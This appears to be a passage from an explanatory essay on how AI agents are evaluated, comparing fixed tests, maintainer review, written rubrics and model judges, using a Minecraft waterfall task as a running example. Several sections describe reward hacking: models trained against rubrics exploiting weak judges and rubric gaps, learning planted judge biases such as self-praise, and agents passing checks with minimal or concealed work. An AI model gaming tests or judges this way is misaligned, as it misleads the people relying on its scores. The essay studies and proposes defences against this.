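where s is the current state of the game, including records that the player can't see. These tasks cover surviving, gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. A creative task has a description and a starting situation but no success function. Examples are "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". Fan and colleagues count the four BASALT tasks as creative.

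A task can lack a coded test of success even when it doesn't call for a judgement of quality. In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues tested agents on four creative tasks, none of which required a beautiful result: finding an ocean, finding a portal, digging a hole and laying a carpet. A programmer could write a passable test for the carpet task by counting carpet blocks, but nobody had, so the researchers estimated success from MineCLIP's scores for the videos.

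Later work has tended to favour the programmatic half. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) concentrates on it because a program can assess the results. *MCU* (2023), another set of Minecraft tasks, reports that only the programmatic half is ready to run and that people couldn't complete many of the creative tasks. One of these is to build a life-sized replica of "your house", which an agent doesn't have.

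A goal can allow many solutions and still have a good fixed test. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to wire lamps with redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical cable. A script presses a button and checks whether the lamps light in the required pattern. Many circuits would work, but the task is only to light the lamps, so the test doesn't need to consider how the wiring looks.

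The researchers can also make the task harder without changing the test. Four lamps need only simple wiring, while 64 lamps require the agent to discover that the signal fades with distance and that a component called a repeater restores it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, levelled off at about 26%. Zhou and colleagues then gave Gemini hints about what it needed to find out, but not the answers, and its score rose to 52.5%.

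Building tasks are closer to the waterfall example. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 723 building instructions that deliberately leave details open, such as "Build an arch bridge". A program checks each result for properties that any good answer should have, rather than comparing it with a single correct answer. For example, every block in the bridge must connect to the ground through other blocks, and the underside must curve.

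For strength, the program simulates the load and calculates

score = min(1, σ_ref / σ_max)

where σ_max is the highest stress anywhere in the structure and σ_ref is the stress in a reference design. The reference for a small arch bridge is a flat one, at 7.8 kilopascals. A good arch reaches only 5.3 and scores 1, while a clumsy one that reached 15.6 would score 0.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, met 84.5% of the requirements for materials but only 55.8% of those for shape, while people met 97.8% and 99.2%. The benchmark includes a category of "creative requests", such as an asymmetrical building or ceilings of different heights. A program can check whether a building is asymmetrical, but this check doesn't measure whether the asymmetry is interesting or looks like a mistake.

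An agent's results depend on the conditions it is tested under, even when nobody disputes what counts as success. Milani and colleagues note that researchers often claimed to have solved the diamond task after showing the agent hidden game records or simplifying the game. After learning from its own play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe, a step towards a diamond, in 15.6% of hour-long attempts in which it could die and start again. When Ryu and colleagues counted only the first 30 minutes and stopped at the first death, the figure was 8.6%.

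An automatic check also makes a larger sample practical, because nobody has to watch the attempts to judge them. Mirror made 128 attempts at the diamond, a total of 128 hours of video, and only 11 at the waterfall. A version trained on recorded key presses found a diamond in seven of the 128 attempts (5.5%), compared with 0.7% for the previous best agent that learned from recordings.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

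Programmers have relied on fixed tests for decades, so programming is a good place to find out how much such tests miss. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch before merging it into the official code.

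METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

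METR used that 68% to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. Even after adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, like a waterfall that is complete but ugly. Others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed incomplete work as well as poor quality.

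The models had only one try at each patch, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, and newer models might do better. The maintainers are also an imperfect standard, since they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Other problems had several reasonable interpretations, but the tests covered only one. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems to produce the Verified version, but similar faults remained. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that these faults arise because a programmer writes a test to check one particular change,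 and the benchmark then applies it to every possible solution. Similarly, a test that requires the agent to use its bucket would reject a waterfall made by diverting a stream.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure more directly what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe building the first version with maintainers to assess whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover style and the project's conventions as well as correctness. The maintainers therefore use their judgement to write the criteria, instead of reading each patch as they did for METR.

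The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, extends the comparison beyond programming with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those of the freelancer who originally did the job, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

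In OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, experienced workers in 44 occupations compare a model's work in their field with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Both benchmarks' results are about a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

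| Benchmark | Standard for success | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The project's tests succeed | A program |
| METR's review | A maintainer would merge the patch | Maintainers, reading each patch |
| FrontierCode | The patch meets the maintainers' criteria for merging | Hidden tests and written criteria |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | Human evaluators, with a freelancer's version beside it |
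| GDPval | The work is at least as good as an expert's | Members of the occupation, comparing blind |

The difference between 2.5% and 47.6% is partly due to the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which were mostly longer and involved more kinds of file, but the standards also differ. GDPval would count a report slightly worse than an expert's as a loss, even though a client might happily accept it. If the expert's report was poor, a model could match it and still produce something that no client would pay for.

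The client for the waterfall is the person who asked for it. Asking whether they would accept the result gives a yes-or-no answer, like a fixed test, but their answer can take beauty into account. This method requires asking them again about every new waterfall.

### When a fixed test is enough

A fixed test is the obvious choice when anything that passes would satisfy the person who set the goal. This is true of the diamond and the lamps, and nearly true of the cave. Apart from a ban on digging down to reach a cave, FindCave's description requires only that the agent be inside one when it stops, so Ryu and colleagues lose little by checking just for that.

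A fixed test can also be a sensible choice for a goal that involves quality, if most agents still fail to complete it. When eight out of nine learned agents can't make a waterfall and photograph it, there is little point in paying judges to compare how the waterfalls look. The test becomes less useful as agents improve. If Mirror's successor passes 11 times out of 11, as people do, researchers will need another way to assess the quality of its waterfalls.

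Whether the agent is trained on the test also matters. Mirror learned from videos of people and was never rewarded for passing, so it had no incentive to exploit the gap between a waterfall that passes and a beautiful one. An agent trained to pass could learn to pour its water over the nearest one-block step, move back and stop. It might score 100%, far higher than Mirror, without making a beautiful waterfall. Lee and colleagues suggest using their building checks as a ready-made reward function, which would create the same incentive.

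Milani and colleagues similarly warn against training agents to maximise simpler measurements, such as counts of mouse clicks, because an agent could easily exploit them. They suggest monitoring how often an agent clicks the right mouse button, which roughly indicates how many blocks it places. People click about 180 times when building a house, so an agent that never clicks has almost certainly not built one.

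Tests and judges also work well together. METR had maintainers read only the patches that passed the tests and assumed the maintainers would reject the rest. Judges of Mirror's waterfalls could likewise skip the seven failed attempts and judge only the four that passed. This saves the most work when few attempts pass, but judges never see a good result that the test wrongly rejects.

METR checked whether the tests were rejecting good patches by giving maintainers 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems. Only one of the problems had a patch that a maintainer would have accepted. Someone using a waterfall test could likewise look at a few of the failures, in case the test wrongly rejected a waterfall made by diverting a stream.

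## Written criteria, model judges and training against them

A fixed test of the waterfall takes little effort to run but leaves out beauty, while human judges can assess beauty but have to watch every attempt. Many developers now use a rubric instead, a written list of criteria that together stand for a good result. A model judge, an AI model that grades another model's work, usually checks each criterion separately. These separate verdicts determine the score, unlike the BASALT judges' answers to specific questions.

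### Writing the criteria

Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from educational research between analytic rubrics, in which the marker scores each criterion separately, and holistic rubrics, in which the marker gives one overall judgement. Holistic marking is faster but less informative.

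For the benchmark described in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), experienced software engineers wrote analytic rubrics for 60 programming tasks. The requests are short and vague, such as "Make this faster", but the rubrics have a median of 22 criteria. The engineers built every task around a place where a leading model had failed. They tested the rubrics on many attempts by several agents to check that the criteria covered what agents do.

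Heiner and colleagues made up a criterion to show the format without revealing a real task. In it, the user wants a program to acknowledge messages from a business partner even when it fails to process them. To meet the criterion, the agent must either make sure that no failed message is lost or warn the user that some may be. A note to the grader includes the instruction "Judge the outcome, not the route" and a list of several acceptable designs.

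The user never mentioned lost messages. About a quarter of the benchmark's criteria concern plausible mistakes of this kind, so a rubric can cover some of the unstated requirements that make task descriptions hard to write. Whoever writes the rubric still has to think of those requirements, but that is easier after watching several agents fail.

The usual score is a weighted share of the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

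R = ( Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers faults, which have negative weights, so an attempt earns points for each fault it avoids. R is therefore between 0 and 1.

### A rubric for the waterfall

The table shows a possible rubric for the waterfall and the scores for two invented attempts. Agent A made a tall, graceful waterfall that drops into a lake, but pressed Escape with only the waterfall's left edge in view. Agent B made a plain five-block waterfall that lands on grass and photographed all of it with a valley behind, but left a cobblestone pillar standing beside the water.

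| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water now falls at least three blocks where the agent poured or diverted it, and none fell there before | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The whole waterfall is in the final frame | 4 | No | Yes |
| The final frame shows no scaffolding | 2 | Yes | No |
| The water lands in a pool, lake or stream | 2 | Yes | No |
| The final frame includes a distant view | 3 | Yes | Yes |
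| The waterfall is beautiful | 5 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 20. A earns 16 points, or 80%, and B earns 11, or 55%, so A wins under the weighted rule.

An all-or-nothing rule passes only attempts that meet every criterion on the list. Both agents fail, so they tie. This rule can never reverse a weighted ranking based on the same list, because any attempt that passes also has the highest possible weighted score. But if the rule covers only the first two criteria, as the minimum for having done the task, B passes and A fails, which reverses the weighted ranking.

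A user who mostly wanted a picture would probably agree with the second result, and one who wanted a waterfall to keep would prefer the first. Anyone who picks a rule for scoring the rubric is deciding how much the waterfall matters relative to the picture, even if they never discuss it.

### Criteria in doubt and criteria that block

Some attempts will be hard to judge on a particular criterion. If the water runs down three steps, dropping one block at each, a judge could reasonably be unsure whether it "falls at least three blocks".

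*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) settles such cases by convention. The benchmark has 100 everyday jobs for AI assistants, 90 of which have rubrics of true-or-false criteria. An attempt must meet every criterion to pass. If it fails none but the judge finds one ambiguous, the benchmark labels the attempt "unresolved" and counts it as not passing.

This prevents an agent from getting credit for a doubtful success, but it may also penalise the agent for the author's vague wording. The convention seems to have had little effect on one part of the results. Of 40,871 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, only ten were unresolved because of an ambiguous safety criterion.

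The all-or-nothing rule mattered much more. In one task, the assistant had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that settled the budget and the timing. It chose the correct restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Of the failures, 518 were solely because the assistant didn't name the required files. Some users would care about the files because they might want to check the choice, but others would only need the restaurant.

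In other benchmarks, an attempt fails only if it misses one of the most important criteria. Heiner and colleagues sort their criteria into four levels of severity and require a full pass on the top two, which contain 374 of the 1,287 criteria. Partial success on one of these counts as a miss. The grader isn't given the severity levels, so they can't influence its verdicts, and the researchers can apply a different rule later without regrading. FrontierCode, the benchmark based on what maintainers would merge, gives zero to any patch that misses a blocking criterion.

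The physics benchmark described by You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, combines blocking criteria with a measure of quality. Physicists turned 56 of their own research projects into tasks and wrote the rubrics. An attempt scores zero if it fails an automatic check of its results or misses a blocking criterion. Otherwise its score is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

where the sums cover only the non-blocking criteria, and sᵢ is 0 for a miss, 1 for partial success and 2 for full success.

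If the first two waterfall criteria are blocking, A scores zero, even though it would have scored 100 on the other four. B gets full marks for its distant view and might get partial credit for beauty, which would give it 100 × (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / (2 × 12), or about 46. A zero therefore means that the agent didn't complete the task, and any higher score measures how well it did a task it completed.

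"Beautiful" fits better among the non-blocking criteria, because as a blocking criterion it would let one judge fail a finished waterfall on taste alone.

### When judges agree on the wrong thing

People often evaluate a rubric by testing whether different judges reach the same verdicts with it. High agreement doesn't show that the rubric measures what its author wanted. Two judges could always agree on whether a picture contains at least fifty blocks of water, but that criterion measures size instead of beauty. Aich and colleagues call this the difference between reliability and validity, and argue that reliable verdicts are necessary for valid ones but don't guarantee them.

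They list nine ways a rubric can fail, and the waterfall rubric fails in several of them. "Beautiful" is subjective language. The three-block minimum is rigid, since it excludes a pretty two-block cascade. An agent could exploit the criterion about a distant view by photographing its waterfall from any hilltop. At least one criterion is also missing, because nothing in the rubric forbids cutting the hillside into a bare wall.

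To measure whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, Aich and colleagues use a formula from the 1970s, the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts on a panel, and n is the number who call the criterion essential. If four of five experts call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. If only one does, the ratio is −0.6.

The researchers calculated these ratios for 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks. Of the 48 rubrics they could check for this, 10 gave more points to the less essential criteria. They also found that an answer that missed only the essential criterion with the least weight would still keep 95% of its score on average, which is more than the 80% Agent A got despite its poor picture.

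However, the panel's five experts were personas simulated by GPT-5.5. The result therefore compares the human authors' weights with a model's judgments of what matters, and where the two differ, the authors may sometimes have been right.

Aich and colleagues also deliberately damaged good rubrics, for example by deleting or merging criteria, and tested whether the faults could be identified. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 56.7% of cases and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified 75.0% of the faults. The comparison favours the classifier, which used measured differences between the damaged rubric and the original, while Opus saw only one version. Someone who has just written a waterfall rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with.

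### Rubrics written by models

Having models write the rubrics would save a lot of work, but Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that rubrics from off-the-shelf models matched human-written ones poorly. Showing a model rubrics from related questions brought its own closer to the human-written ones. Reviewers for the physics benchmark checked that each rubric contained real insight from someone who had done the research, because they associated vague, uninformative criteria with AI.

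*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows a more specific weakness. Thirty people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could send comments, edit the work directly or change the criteria. After each round, a model turned what they had done into new criteria, which they could correct.

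The researchers then went back to the agent's first attempts, before anyone had helped it, and scored them with two kinds of rubric:

| Task | Rubric written by a model alone | Rubric developed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 98.3% | 82.3% |
| Charts | 88.7% | 66.4% |

The people later revised these attempts, often several times, so the attempts weren't nearly perfect. A rubric that gives almost everything close to full marks also leaves little room to distinguish a good abstract from a very good one.

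The comparison slightly favours the rubrics developed with users, because their criteria came partly from complaints about the same first attempts. A rubric full of absurd demands would also produce low scores, so a low score alone doesn't show that a rubric is good. Even so, the model had plainly missed things that the users cared about enough to fix.

The method suits someone who can't describe a beautiful waterfall in advance. They could look at the agent's picture and drag the camera to the left, and a model could add the criterion that the waterfall should be right of centre. They would only have to recognise whether the new criterion was what they meant.

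Wang, Gandhi and colleagues also found that about 68% of people's criteria for abstracts, and 71% for charts, appeared in most other people's rubrics for the same task. For the waterfall, most people would probably want the whole fall in the picture, while a preference for a delicate fall over a grand one would be personal.

The agents also learned from these sessions. By the end they met 94.4% of the requirements about web-page code for the charts, but they still missed 50–60% of what people had wanted in colour and visual emphasis, depending on the training method.

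### How well model judges match people

Model judges can be fairly good at checking whether something exists. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) built a Minecraft agent in which one copy of GPT-4o writes code to build a structure and another, the critic, uses a screenshot to decide whether the task is done. The agent made ten attempts at each of five structures, from a three-block pole to a three-tier pyramid, and Smyth and Suglia checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

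The critic marked 20 of 50 attempts as successes, and 18 of those were correct. Both errors were among the four pyramids it passed. A single view shows all of a pole but only part of a pyramid, which may explain why both errors were pyramids. The agent also chose where to stand for the screenshot, and Smyth and Suglia found that it sometimes chose badly. A waterfall agent could get a false pass from a critic in the same way if it hid its scaffolding out of view.

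Koc and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer judge than GPT-4o, on 278 verdicts about single criteria, and it agreed with people on 89.9% of them. People had passed 73% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed 73% of the time, which makes the 89.9% less impressive. The model passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed.

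Small error rates add up when a waterfall must meet every criterion to pass. If the judge wrongly fails 16 in 202 criteria, or about 8%, and its mistakes are independent, a waterfall that meets all six criteria will pass only 61% of the time. If only two criteria can block it, it will pass 85% of the time. The researchers chose the 278 verdicts to include enough of each kind, so these percentages are rough, but they support having few blocking criteria.

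A judge can also be good at individual criteria and poor at saying which attempt is better. Heiner and colleagues compared three model graders with a software engineer:

| Grader | Agreement on single criteria | Same choice of the better attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 of 15 |

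GPT-6 Astra agreed with the engineer on criteria as often as anyone did, but it was little better than chance at choosing the better attempt. Fifteen pairs are too few to be confident about this second result. The agreement on criteria may be inflated, because both engineers saw the graders' verdict whenever the three models were unanimous.

Model judges may also favour models from their own family. When You et al. had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade some of the physics attempts, it graded Claude models more leniently than their usual grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had.

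None of these tests required the judge to decide whether something was beautiful. The studies of photographs and generated images described earlier are closer to that task. In EZCAM, an automatic score agreed with people less often when two photographs were close in quality. On images that divided opinion, even a model trained on each person's ratings did only moderately better than chance. A model judge could therefore probably tell a clean waterfall from a flooded hillside, but would be much less reliable at choosing between two good waterfalls.

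### Training against a rubric

A rubric score is a number, so developers can use it as a reward. In the usual method, a language model writes several answers to the same question, a model judge scores them, and training makes above-average answers more likely. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It may also learn to exploit gaps in the rubric, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

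Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their May 2026 study to separate these problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

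To measure the exploitation of judge errors, the researchers checked the model every 25 steps and looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit. They counted the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

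By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes were false, according to the panel. The judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. With the waterfall rubric, a weak judge might accept some water at the bottom of the frame as a pool.

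The panel is an imperfect reference. In a comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's own members, so some of its supposed errors may have been ordinary disagreements. GPT-4o-mini did worse than all of them, so ordinary disagreement is a less likely explanation for its rising error rate.

The researchers then looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

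On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness. They rated them lower for factual correctness (by 0.85 points), relevance (1.10), concision (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong. After training, the answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

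The waterfall rubric has the same bias. Its only criterion about what to leave out is the ban on scaffolding, worth 2 of the 20 points. If the author added points for trees, flowers and a second waterfall, an agent could earn them all with an overcrowded picture.

The 78.4% figure should be treated with some caution, because the judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions. These listed five aspects of quality and told the judges to score an answer that covers many items but gets several wrong lower than a shorter, accurate one. That is very close to the fault the study found. The judges were also all models, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. Still, the instructions seem reasonable for medical advice, since few patients would want a longer answer with more mistakes.

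With a stronger training judge, overall quality still declined, but by less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science.

The researchers also found a way to detect when training has stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when it couldn't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being shown them. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

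### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this in June by adding a known one. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second looked for a particular feature. The model's reward was

J = J_clean + 0.5b

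where J_clean is the normal score and b is 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 if it didn't. Because the researchers recorded both parts, they could see when the model began earning its reward from the feature instead of from better answers.

They planted four biases, one at a time, in favour of certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. The small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, the favoured feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

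The model tended to start exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training then rewarded the feature along with the good work, so it became more common before the model began to exploit it. If a judge gave higher scores for sunsets, and agents that made good waterfalls also happened to finish late in the day, training would probably lead agents to exploit the sunset bias quickly. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

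Some biases did more harm than others. On the medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. Training with a judge biased towards self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Training with a judge biased towards certain words raised it to 44.4, a smaller gain than with the clean judge, but a developer who saw only that gain might not notice that anything was wrong.

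### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

One remedy is to vary the criteria rewarded during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and calculates the weighted score from the rest. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing at many steps, while an answer that is good in most respects still scores well.

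If only the second, third and fifth waterfall criteria were kept, A would score 5 points out of 9 and B 7, so B would win that step even though A scores higher on the full rubric. Over many steps the random choices roughly balance out.

Random removal works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a neat layout and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole improved the results further.

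They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly tested them on other questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Medical: best score | Medical: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
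| 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. In science, leaving out half the criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The model trained on the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end, and the one trained with half the criteria left out fell 16.4.

Stopping training at the peak would have given much better results. With the full rubric, the science model's best score was about 10 points higher than the best late average in the table. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a judge that isn't used in training. These checks can be infrequent, which matters because the stronger judge here cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

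Dropout can't add a missing criterion either. An agent that turns the hillside into a bare wall loses no points, whichever criteria are kept, because none of the six in the waterfall rubric covers the hillside.

### The case for using a rubric

Gaming is a poor reason to prefer other kinds of learned reward over rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier research found the same rise and fall in quality when models were trained against reward models. With a rubric, a developer can at least see which criteria a model has learned to exploit and can rewrite them, which is easier than changing how a reward model judges beauty.

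Training on a rubric can also produce real gains. In the planted-bias study, the model from the clean run improved on medical questions, but its score on a general writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

The evidence against using rubrics is much stronger for training than for grading. As with a fixed test, a good score is decent evidence of a good waterfall, but weaker evidence if the agent has trained on the rubric.

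The simplest approach for a single waterfall may be to give the agent the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the instructions, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1, far more than the trained models scored without seeing the criteria. Someone who just wants a waterfall has no reason to hide the criteria, whereas a benchmark such as sudo L7 has to hide them because it tests whether the agent can work them out.

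The agent could then be fairly sure of meeting the first five criteria. By Sibley's argument, meeting them wouldn't guarantee that the waterfall was beautiful, so the author can't safely delete the sixth. To apply it, a person or a model still has to look at the picture and form an opinion.
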